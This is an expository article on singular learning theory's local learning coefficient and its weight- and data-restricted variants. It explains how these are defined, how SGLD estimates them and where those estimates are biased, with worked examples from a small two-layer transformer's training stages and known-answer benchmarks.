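# Weight-restricted learning coefficients: locating where and when a neural network changes during training

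## What a learning coefficient measures, and the model in which it was first applied part by part

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how tightly training data constrain the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Many other settings close to the trained weights usually perform almost as well. The LLC measures how fast this set of settings shrinks as the required performance gets closer to that of the trained weights, so a low value means that the data constrain the weights only loosely. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a particular setting of the weights and gave a way to estimate it for large networks.

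A network as a whole has one learning coefficient. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) computed separate coefficients for the parts of a small language model at many points in its training, to see which parts changed and when (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*).

### The model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training starts from random weights and takes many thousands of steps, each of which computes the average loss on a batch of text and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Researchers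 save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can go back to any of them later.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Each vector starts out as a code for the token at its position, and attention heads then add information to it. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, in shares that sum to one. It collects information from the vectors at those positions in proportion to the shares and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Heads are arranged in layers, and a head in the second layer reads vectors that the first layer has already added to, so the effects of two heads can combine. After the last layer, the network converts each vector into probabilities for the next token.

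Wang and colleagues used the same kind of transformer that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had followed through training with the whole-model coefficient in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It has two layers of eight heads, vectors of length 256, and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and it handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Unlike ordinary transformers, it has no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each position separately. It has 3,355,016 weights. These sizes imply that each head has about 33,000 weights and the sixteen heads together have about half a million. Nearly all the other weights are in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

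Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens from a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. The model is very small by current standards, but they chose it because other researchers had already worked out by hand much of what such a network computes, which gave them something to compare their results with.

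### What the heads do

Some heads follow a simple rule. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. In "the cat sat", for example, it copies information about "cat" into the vector at "sat". A current-token head attends mostly from each position to itself.

An induction head predicts B after A B … A, whatever A and B are, and it depends on a head in an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A previous-token head in the first layer has already added to the vector at "sat" the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the second layer attends to the position whose vector records a preceding "cat" and makes the token there, "sat", more probable as the next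 token. Because the rule works for any tokens, Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. One-layer models do not develop induction heads, because the rule takes two heads in sequence.

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that a model can memorize and complete. The tokens may be adjacent, as when the tokenizer splits "Supreme" into "S", "up" and "reme" and the model has to predict "reme", or they may be separated, as with an opening bracket and the closing bracket some words later. The multigrams that matter in Wang and colleagues' work are typically three or four tokens long and often contiguous. Completing multigrams differs from induction because the model has to store the continuation of each multigram in its weights, whereas an induction head copies the continuation from earlier in the text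 and can use one rule for every case.

To find out what a head does, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with zero, its average, or its value on some other text, and look at which predictions get worse. If ablating a second-layer head makes "sat" much less probable after the second "The cat" but does not affect the completion of "Supreme", that is good evidence that the head contributes to induction. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers. Wang and colleagues classified heads as previous-token, current-token or induction heads by their behaviour. They called all the others multigram heads, a label the rest of their study relies on, because ablating those heads tends to do most damage to the prediction of multigrams. Because these are simply the remaining heads, they need not all do the same job.

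### The coefficient as a volume

Take a network with trained weights w\*, and suppose that no nearby setting has a lower loss. Choose a small tolerance t and collect all the settings near w\* whose loss exceeds that of w\* by less than t. This set has a volume V(t) in the space of weights. As t goes to zero the volume shrinks, and Watanabe's theory gives the form that the shrinking must take:

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1)

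The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest case, when m equals 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to t^λ.

With a single weight the volume is a length, and one can do the calculation by hand.

| Loss near the minimum | Weights within tolerance t | Length at t = 0.01 | Length at t = 0.0001 | λ |
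|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | between −t^(1/2) and t^(1/2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | between −t^(1/2)/10 and t^(1/2)/10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | between −t^(1/4) and t^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused weight) | the whole neighbourhood | no change | no change | 0 |

The tolerance falls by a factor of 100 from one length column to the next. For w², the length falls by a factor of 10, which is 100 to the power 1/2. For w⁴, it falls by a factor of about 3.2, which is 100 to the power 1/4. An unused weight can take any value at any tolerance.

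In the row for 100w², the valley is ten times narrower than the one for w², but the coefficient is the same because the steepness changes the constant c and does not change the exponent. Hoogland and colleagues warn for this reason against picturing the coefficient as the breadth of a basin. However, λ describes the limit of very small t. At any fixed tolerance the constant still matters, and a steep valley holds fewer good weights than a shallow one.

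Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient in terms of information. Specifying a region that fills half of a given volume takes one bit, a quarter takes two bits, and so on. Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of weights that meet it by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. The coefficient is thus the amount of extra information about the weights needed to halve an error that is already small. This is half a bit for a weight with loss w², a quarter of a bit for a weight with loss w⁴, and zero for an unused weight.

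When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the coefficients add. Both w₁² + w₂² and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ have λ = 1, although the second has three weights instead of two. The coefficients do not add when weights multiply each other. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 at the origin, since each weight can vary freely as long as the other is close to zero. In w₁²w₂² the two weights have equal exponents, which introduces the logarithm. The volume shrinks like t^(1/2) times −log t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

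### Why one cannot simply count the weights

The learning coefficient λ doesn't need to be measured for the models of classical statistics, because they are regular. In a regular model, different parameter values give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix is positive in every direction. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters change. Under these conditions, the loss is approximately quadratic around its minimum, and λ is d/2 at every minimum for a model with d parameters.

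Neural networks break both conditions, as an example with two weights shows. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input unchanged. Every pair with ab = 1 gives this output, so the best settings form a curve. The loss stays the same along this curve and rises only when the weights move off it. The coefficient is therefore 1/2, the same as for a one-weight model that meets both conditions.

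The same kind of freedom exists inside every attention head. In the model described above, a head's weights form four 256-by-32 matrices, which the network uses in pairs. Applying any invertible 32-by-32 transformation to one matrix of a pair and undoing it in the other leaves the head's output unchanged. This makes about 2,000 of a head's 33,000 weights redundant whatever the text, and any further redundancy depends on the data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes 2λ as the network's effective dimension at a given solution, meaning the number of weights that a regular model of equal complexity would have.

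Watanabe's learning coefficient is a property of a whole model and its best possible fit. The local version of Lau and colleagues is a property of a particular minimum, so it can differ between two networks with the same architecture. Lau's team trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. All the networks had the same number of weights and most reached almost zero training loss, so neither parameter count nor training loss could have distinguished them. But the runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum ended with lower coefficients and did better on unseen images.

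The learning coefficient λ also has a more formal link to information. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) considers transmitting n data points by first sending a description of a model and then the data in a code built on that model. It proves that a code exists whose length exceeds the best possible by about λ log n. The older theory of description length had such results only for regular models.

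The estimated λ of the two-layer language model is far below half its parameter count. The model has 3,355,016 parameters, half of which is about 1.68 million, while the first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) plots the estimate on an axis marked from 140 to 180. The absolute figure may not be accurate, because it comes from a sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, whose settings affect the result, and nobody knows the true value for a transformer. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their values, but they have reason to think the order is right, so that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true coefficient. Most of what follows relies on such comparisons.

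### Five stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the whole model's coefficient at successive checkpoints and plotted it against the training step. They smoothed the curve and treated each plateau, where the slope against the logarithm of the step is close to zero, as the boundary between two stages of training.

Hoogland and colleagues divide the curve at its plateaus for a reason that comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights, and after n examples the probability concentrates on the region with the smallest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the region's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose that region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and a coefficient 20 higher. With few examples, most of the probability is on A because it is simpler. At just under 20,000 examples, B's better fit begins to outweigh its added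 complexity, and the probability moves to B within a short span. The coefficient would then stay flat, jump, and stay flat again. Training by small steps is a different process from Bayesian updating, and they offer the comparison as an analogy that guides the method. They therefore looked for independent evidence of the plateaus in the model's behaviour and in its heads.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What formed |
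|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram prediction |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Multigrams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

In LM1 the model learns bigrams, meaning it learns to predict the next token from the current one alone, such as "out" after "ab". Its predictions come closest to the bigram frequencies in the training data around the end of the stage, when they are within 0.3 of the lowest possible cross-entropy. In LM2 it learns common sequences of three and four tokens. This requires information about token positions, and an ablation shows that the model begins to use it at the start of the stage. Setting the position codes to zero makes almost no difference to the loss before step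 900 and a growing difference afterwards.

The model builds the induction mechanism during LM3 and LM4. Through both stages, two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the preceding token. During LM4, two second-layer heads begin to attend from the second occurrence of a token to its first, and the model starts to predict tokens late in a text markedly better than early ones. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the improvement is in predicting the pieces of the name "Dursley" from its second appearance on. The four heads had already begun to read from and write to matching parts of the shared vector in LM2, well before their attention patterns showed signs of the mechanism.

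LM5 is the long final stage, which Wang and colleagues describe as convergence, though the loss still falls by 0.34 over its 33,000 steps, nearly twice as much as in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues say only that they found nothing significant there with their measures, and that the estimates are noisy late in training.

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs that Hoogland and colleagues made with different random starts, while LM5 split further in three of them. The stage boundaries depend on how densely one samples checkpoints and how much one smooths the curve. The stages coincide with changes in behaviour, which is good evidence that the curve tracks something real, but this is a correlation in one small architecture, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim a causal link.

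The fall in LM3 is harder to explain. The Bayesian picture above accounts for rises in the coefficient, but in LM3 the coefficient falls while the loss improves. In a second transformer, which they trained on synthetic regression problems, the coefficient fell much more, by 12.3 and then 44.1 over two successive stages. Many weights in one kind of layer shrank to nearly zero at the same time, which might explain part of the fall. For the language model, they offer only a guess about interaction between heads, and they call a full theoretical account an open problem.

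A coefficient for the whole model cannot answer a question like that, because it is one number for sixteen heads and several tables of weights. A drop of 1.57 might come from one head becoming much simpler while the others went on learning, or from every part becoming slightly simpler. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out between plateaus. If a fall in one head cancelled a rise in another, the total would not change. The researchers did find the heads that make up the induction mechanism, but they used scores designed for that purpose, and such a score can be designed only after someone has described the mechanism. For a part of the network whose function is still unknown, the curve shows the step at which something changed but not where in the network it changed.

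## Restricting the coefficient to some weights and some data

Wang and colleagues keep the definition of the coefficient as a volume exponent, but restrict it to find out which part of a network changed at a given step. They vary only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, compute the loss on only one kind of text, such as computer code, or do both.

### One component at a time

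The weights w split into two lists, v for the weights of the chosen component and u for all the others. For a head of the two-layer model, v holds about 33,000 numbers and u holds the other 3.3 million. The trained weights w\* split into u\* and v\* in the same way. Wang and colleagues write the space of all weight settings as W = U × V, where U and V are the spaces of settings for u and v.

Now keep u at its trained value and move only v. Let ℓ(u, v) be the average loss on text from the training distribution q. The volume of component settings that do nearly as well as the trained one is

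vol(t) = volume of the set of all v in B with |ℓ(u\*, v) − ℓ(u\*, v\*)| < t

Read aloud, this is the volume of all settings v, in a region B around v\*, whose loss differs from the trained loss by less than the tolerance t while the rest of the network stays as it is. The region B has to be small enough that no setting in it has a lower loss than v\*. The weight-refined coefficient (wrLLC) is then

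λ(w\*; V) = −lim(t→0) log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ]

The fraction compares the volume at half the tolerance with the volume at the full tolerance, and the limit is taken as the tolerance goes to zero. As with the whole model's coefficient, the result is the number of extra bits needed to halve a small error, but now only the component's weights have to be specified.

The coefficient depends on the frozen weights as well as the head's own weights. If later layers don't use the head's output, every setting of v gives the same loss, so the coefficient is zero no matter how complex the head's attention pattern is.

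### One kind of text at a time

Refining the coefficient by data means replacing q with another distribution q′, and ℓ with the average loss ℓ′ on text from q′. The rest of the definition stays the same. The data-refined coefficient (drLLC), λ(w\*; q′), lets all the weights vary, while λ(w\*; V, q′) lets only the component's weights vary. With all the weights and the training distribution, the formula gives the ordinary coefficient.

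For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, predicts a·x + b·y, the right answer is x + y, and x and y vary independently around zero. The average squared error is (a−1)² times the average of x², plus (b−1)² times the average of y². The coefficient is 1 for the whole model and 1/2 for b alone. If q′ contains only cases with y = 0, the term in b disappears, and the coefficient falls to 1/2 for the whole model and 0 for b alone. The weights that a language model uses to close brackets would behave like b on text without brackets.

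But if y is nonzero in only one case out of a thousand, b still has a coefficient of 1/2, because rarity makes the error less steep in b without changing the exponent. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a general version of this: two distributions yield the same coefficient if the probabilities they assign to any input differ by at most some fixed factor. They add that estimates on the two distributions can still differ, since every estimate uses a tolerance above zero.

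Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have a higher coefficient on code than on the training text, because code repeats itself so often. If code makes up a fifth of the training text, and the trained weights are a minimum both on code and on the rest, then any change to the weights that raises the loss on code raises the training loss by at least a fifth as much. So all settings within tolerance t on the training text are within 5t on code, and the exact coefficient on code cannot be higher than the coefficient on the training text. If an estimate on code is higher, the cause must be either the steepness of the loss at a finite tolerance or weights that are not at a minimum.

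### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

Under these definitions, the whole model's coefficient cannot in general be divided among its sixteen heads to find which of them caused the fall of 1.57 in stage LM3. In the table, u and v are single weights that each stand for one component, and both have a trained value of 0.

| Loss | Whole | u alone | v alone | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
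| u² + v⁴ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (v + u²)² | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The parts add up exactly for u² + v⁴, where each weight has its own term in the loss. Ji and colleagues state that this also happens when the loss behaves like a sum of squared errors and the weights can change each error independently of the others.

With (u + v)², both components affect the same output, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. The settings within tolerance t form a strip along the line u + v = 0 whose width is proportional to t^(1/2), so the whole has a coefficient of 1/2. If v is frozen at zero, it can no longer cancel changes in u, so u has to stay within t^(1/2) of zero. The same holds for v when u is frozen, so each component also has a coefficient of 1/2. Summing the coefficients of redundant components therefore counts their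 shared constraint more than once.

Ji and colleagues obtain u²v² from a model with the output a + b − ab, trained to a = b = 1, where u = a − 1 and v = b − 1. The trained model's output is 1. It stays at 1 if either a or b is set to 0, but drops to 0 if both are. While b is 1, a can take any value without changing the output, so its coefficient is zero, and the same is true of b while a is 1. Measuring or ablating the components one at a time therefore misses their large joint effect.

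The coefficients also change abruptly with small changes in the trained values. At a = 1 and b = 0.9 the model's output is still 1, but a must now stay at 1 to keep it there, because b no longer fully compensates for changes in a. So a has a coefficient of 1/2 and b has 0. Two networks that compute the same thing can therefore have different coefficients for the same component.

Ji and colleagues prove that when the loss is exactly quadratic, the value for a group of components is at most the sum of the values for its members, with equality only if the components are uncoupled. The proof covers estimates at a finite tolerance as well as in the limit. It does not apply to the loss u²v², which has no quadratic part at the origin.

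Since V can be any set of weights, one remedy is to measure the coefficient of a pair or larger group of heads and compare it with the sum of the heads' individual coefficients. A joint coefficient below the sum suggests that the heads share constraints, and one above it suggests joint dependence. This works for a suspected group, but measuring every group is impractical, because sixteen heads form 120 pairs and thousands of larger groups.

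A component's coefficient also depends on how one divides up the network. Lau and colleagues prove that the ordinary coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, but a component's coefficient is only guaranteed to stay the same under such changes within V. For example, if one describes the loss (u + v)² by the variables s = u + v and d = u − v, it becomes s², and the coefficients of the parts are 1/2 and 0, which add up to the coefficient of the whole. The architecture sets the boundaries of a head, but the computation a researcher cares about may be spread across several heads or take up only part of one.

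### The trained weights have to be at a minimum

The region B in the definition exists only if no nearby setting of the component has a lower loss than the trained one. For a weight-refined coefficient, this has to hold only when v moves and u stays fixed. That is a weaker condition than a minimum in all the weights, but most checkpoints still fail it. The loss of the two-layer model fell by 1.22 during stage LM2, so training was still finding better settings throughout that stage, and the heads were among the weights it was changing.

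The volume formula is useless at such a point because it gives 1 for every head, whatever the head's size or function. On a slope, the settings whose loss lies within t of the current loss form a thin slab whose thickness is proportional to t. Estimates behave differently because they rely on the average loss of sampled settings near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues work out a case with one weight in which the estimate is negative, which a true coefficient never is, because the sampled settings have a lower loss than the checkpoint.

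Changing the data can break the condition even at the end of training. Suppose half of the training text is code and half is prose, a certain weight would ideally be 1 for code and −1 for prose, and the loss on each is the squared distance from its ideal value. Training settles on 0, where the two gradients cancel. On code alone, the loss still decreases from 0 towards 1, so the trained weight is not a minimum of that loss. A similar failure is likely for any q′ that differs much from q.

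Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check for a minimum in practice and that a network is unlikely to be at one during training. They justify using the estimates anyway by citing several earlier studies in which the estimates gave a useful signal about how networks develop.

### Measuring change from the model's own predictions

The condition becomes easy to meet if one stops asking how well the altered network predicts the text and asks how far its predictions have moved. Ji and colleagues replace the loss with

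K(v) = average over texts x of KL( p(· | x; u\*, v\*) ‖ p(· | x; u\*, v) )

Here p(· | x; u, v) denotes the probabilities that the network with weights u and v gives to each possible next token after the text x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the altered network's average extra loss compared with the original's when the next token is drawn from the original network's probabilities. It is zero if the two networks agree and positive otherwise. So K is zero at v\* and never negative, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum of K on any choice of texts. In the example of code and prose, the weight at 0 is now a minimum on code as well, with a coefficient of 1/2.

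*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same replacement in the volume law for whole networks, to study networks far from any minimum of the loss.

The new coefficient, however, measures how tightly the network's current predictions constrain its weights, whether or not those predictions are good. Even in a network with random weights, heads can therefore have sizeable coefficients. The divergence also depends on the probabilities of all tokens, whereas the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Moving probability from one wrong token to another therefore raises the divergence but leaves the loss unchanged. The two measures agree when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in the text, so they should differ most early in training, when most of the change in heads takes place.

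### Exact results and bounds

Nobody has computed the exact coefficient of a head in a trained language model, but theorems limit its possible values, and exact values are known for simplified components.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the coefficient at any local minimum is at least half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards quadratically. Their proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes a sum of squares in some variables plus a remainder in the others, which is nonnegative and flatter than quadratic. Dropping the remainder can only lower the loss, so more weight settings fall below a given loss threshold, which can only lower the coefficient. The sum of squares that is left has a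 coefficient of exactly half the rank. The proof doesn't require the variables to be all the weights of a network, so the bound also holds for a single head if that head's weights are at a local minimum.

The bound can be far from the true value. The losses w⁴ and u²v² both have a Hessian of rank zero, but their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2. Muta and Imaizumi also require the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, violate this condition, and experiments on them did not clearly support the bound. Softmax attention should satisfy the condition.

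The coefficient is at most half the number of weights it is restricted to, because a smooth loss rises no faster than quadratically near a minimum. This bound is about 16,400 for a head of the two-layer model. Each head has about 2,000 redundant weights, which lower the bound to 15,360 when the matrices have full rank.

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, compute the exact coefficient for the two matrices that determine where an attention head attends. They freeze the rest of the network and train these matrices to reproduce the attention pattern of a fixed "teacher" head. Their inputs are graphs, so each node attends to other nodes, whereas each position in a language model attends to earlier positions. The product of the two matrices determines the attention scores, and its rank is the number of independent features of the inputs that affect the scores.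 The paper assumes that any change to this product changes the attention somewhere in the data.

For 256 by 32 matrices, the size in the two-layer model, their formula gives the values below. The last column uses the same reasoning for the case where one of the two matrices is also frozen.

| Rank of the teacher's product | Half the Hessian rank | Exact coefficient of the pair | Each matrix alone |
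|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7,680 | 7,680 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 2,016 | 4,920 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 0 | 3,968 | 0 |

A teacher with a simpler pattern gives a lower coefficient, as a measure of complexity should. The table also shows both ways that adding coefficients can fail. At rank 32 the two matrices' coefficients sum to 8,192, which is 512 too high because the matrices share the redundancy. At rank 8 they sum to 2,048, less than half of the true value, and at rank 0 each matrix appears completely unconstrained.

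Varadarajan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of symmetry. A finite symmetry, such as relabelling the nodes of a graph, maps each setting of the weights to a few separate ones and does not change the coefficient. Only a continuous symmetry, which lets the weights move continuously without any effect, lowers it. Their values hold at one balanced choice of the two matrices in which the unused columns are zero. They have not worked out other choices with the same product or yet tested any estimator against the formula.

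The nearest result for MLPs, which most language models have and the two-layer model lacks, is in Kurumadani (2026), *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. The three layers are the inputs, one layer of hidden units, and the outputs. Kurumadani supposes that some hidden units are spare, with all their weights at zero, and bounds how much they add to the coefficient. To compute the bound, one adds up the powers in the activation function's series, smallest first, for as long as the total is at most the number of input weights on the spare units and the count of powers added is at most the number of output weights. The bound is half that count.

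Take one input, one output and the activation function tanh, whose series has one term at each of the powers 1, 3, 5 and so on. Four spare units have four input weights and four output weights, which gives a limit of 4 on the sum of the powers and so covers the terms with powers 1 and 3. The units' eight weights therefore add at most 1 to the coefficient, whereas eight weights of a regular model would add 4. With one input, the bound agrees with the values already known exactly, but in other cases it can be too high. For a network with no activation function, d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a target of zero, the bound is d²/2, while the true value is 3d²/8 when d is even.

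Both Varadarajan's and Kurumadani's results assume that the network can match its target perfectly. This is automatic when the target is the model's own predictions. But training almost never leaves a matrix with exactly rank 8, or a hidden unit with weights of exactly zero, so a theorem of Ji and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary checkpoints. It uses the number of independent ways in which small changes to a component's weights can alter the predictions on a fixed set of inputs, to first order. If this number is the same at every setting near the trained one, the coefficient is exactly half of it. The loss (v + u²)² shows why the number must be constant. With v frozen, the number is 0 at u = 0 but 1 everywhere else nearby, and the coefficient is 1/4 instead of 0.

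If every non-redundant change to a head's weights affects the predictions for some text, however slightly, then the theorem gives every head of the two-layer model the same exact coefficient of 15,360, whether the head does induction or has memorized thousands of multigrams. Wang and colleagues expect their estimates to rank heads correctly, but the exact values would all be tied. Hoogland and colleagues' estimates for the entire model are also about a hundred times smaller than this value for a single head. Estimates can still differ between heads because, at a tolerance above zero, a direction with a very faint effect counts almost the same as one with no effect.

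## Estimating the coefficient, and checks against known answers

Nobody can directly measure the volume of good settings for a head with 33,000 weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate its exponent by sampling. They move the head's weights at random near their trained values and record how much the loss rises on average.

### The sampling procedure

They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with random noise added at every step. For one head at one checkpoint, the procedure is:

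1. Start with all weights at their trained values.
2. Draw a batch of text, compute the gradient of the loss, and keep only the part that belongs to the head, so that the rest of the network stays fixed.
3. Move the head's weights a small step down the gradient, pull them slightly back towards their trained values, and add noise.
4. Record the loss, and repeat from step 2.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by a constant, nβ.

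For a data-refined estimate, all the batches come from the chosen kind of text. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, write step 3 as

v ← v − (ε/2) · [ nβ · ∇ℓ(v) + γ · (v − v\*) ] + √ε · η

and step 5 gives the estimate

λ̂ = nβ · [ average loss of the draws − loss at v\* ]

Here ε is the step size, ∇ℓ(v) is the gradient on the batch, η is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers, n is the dataset size, and β is an inverse temperature. A larger nβ concentrates the draws on weights with low loss. The tether strength γ controls the pull back towards v\*, which keeps the draws from wandering along flat directions to distant solutions.

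Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200. For each estimate they ran four independent chains of 200 draws with no burn-in, keeping every draw from the start. This does little harm at these settings, because the tether alone makes the influence of the starting point fade within about ten steps. With nβ = 30, an average loss increase of 0.1 gives an estimate of 3.

The factor nβ comes from the volume law. Without a tether, a long chain with tiny steps visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is the setting's excess loss over the minimum. If the volume of settings with excess loss below K grows like K^λ, the density of volume at K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The excess losses of the draws then have a density proportional to K^(λ−1) · exp(−nβK), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean by nβ therefore gives λ.

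Watanabe proved a version of this for real data. Under technical conditions, the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows if β is a constant divided by log n. The head-by-head study uses nβ = 30, which with a constant of 1 corresponds to a dataset of only about 150 examples, so it is far from that limit.

### How the settings change the answer

A single weight x with loss ½μx² shows what the tether does. The curvature μ is the second derivative of the loss, and the true coefficient is 1/2 for every positive μ. With the tether, the draws of x follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). Their average excess loss is ½μ times this variance, so the weight contributes

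½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. When the loss is quadratic, the estimate for a whole head is the sum of such terms over its independent directions.

The table gives the contribution of one direction. The last column uses the settings Hitchcock and Hoogland chose for the benchmark described below, with n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n.

| Curvature μ | True coefficient | nβ = 30, γ = 200 | The same, with steps of 0.001 | nβ ≈ 72,000, γ = 1 |
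|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.3 | 0.50 |

At Wang and colleagues' settings, the estimate is a soft count of steep directions. A direction with curvature μ contributes half its true value when μ = γ/(nβ) = 6.7. Well below that, its contribution is nearly proportional to μ, so for a head with only shallow directions the estimate is close to a multiple of the Hessian's trace, the sum of the curvatures. Raising nβ or lowering γ brings more directions into the count.

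Directions that are flatter than quadratic contribute almost nothing to the estimate. A weight with loss w⁴ has a true coefficient of 1/4, but it adds only about 0.002 because the tether keeps it within about 0.07 of its trained value, where w⁴ is tiny.

The fourth column accounts for SGLD's finite step size. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the exact variance of the draws for a tethered quadratic loss. In the notation used here, finite steps multiply the variance by 1/(1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/4). This factor is close to 1 for shallow directions, but at μ = 100 it makes the contribution five times too large, and above about μ = 127 the draws diverge.

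These figures assume that Wang and colleagues' code applies the step size as in the formula above. It probably does, because both studies used the same library, devinterp. Wang's team also found curvatures of up to about 5,000 for the whole model at some points in training. They did not report the largest curvature within single heads, so it is unclear how often this problem affects their estimates. In a real network the loss stops being quadratic far from the checkpoint, which limits the swings, but the resulting average no longer measures the local geometry.

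### Networks with known coefficients

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no activation functions in between. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its weights are highly redundant, and mathematicians have worked out its exact coefficients. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among such a network's optimal weight settings. Lau and colleagues had tested SGLD against this lowest value, which is only a lower bound for the randomly generated weights they used.

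Hitchcock and Hoogland generate weight settings whose coefficient they know exactly. The "special" settings have the lowest possible coefficient, and the "generic" ones are usually less degenerate. For example, suppose two 2-by-2 matrices have to multiply to zero. The coefficient is 3/2 if both matrices are zero, and 2 if one is zero and the other is invertible. A good sampler should tell these cases apart even though the network computes the same function in both.

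The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four other samplers on 100 problems for each size of network. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD are adaptive versions of SGLD that give each weight its own step size based on how large its recent gradients were. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum. The special settings come from networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. The generic ones come from networks with at most about 10,000, because the exact calculation is infeasible for larger networks. Each estimate takes 50,000 steps, and Hitchcock and Hoogland discard the first 90% of them.

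All five samplers had an average error close to zero at some step size. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. With plain SGLD, the step sizes that gave the right average also caused a significant fraction of runs to break down numerically. The advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear at 100,000 weights.

The errors also depended on the kind of setting. On the small networks, where generic and special settings can be compared, SGLD was accurate at generic settings but underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic settings, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. This could affect comparisons between heads, because the same sampler may overestimate the coefficient for one head and underestimate it for another if the two are degenerate in different ways.

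Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often pairs of estimates had the same order as the true coefficients. The adaptive samplers did better at this too, over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks, and they ordered pairs well at step sizes too small for accurate values. That supports trusting the order of estimates more than their values. But in the class of about 10 million weights, for example, the widths range from 500 to 2,000, and by Aoyagi's formula the true coefficient of a special setting is roughly a quarter to a half of the squared width. A sampler could therefore order most pairs correctly just by distinguishing wide networks from narrow ones. The heads of a transformer all have the same shape, so ordering them is harder, and the benchmark does not test it.

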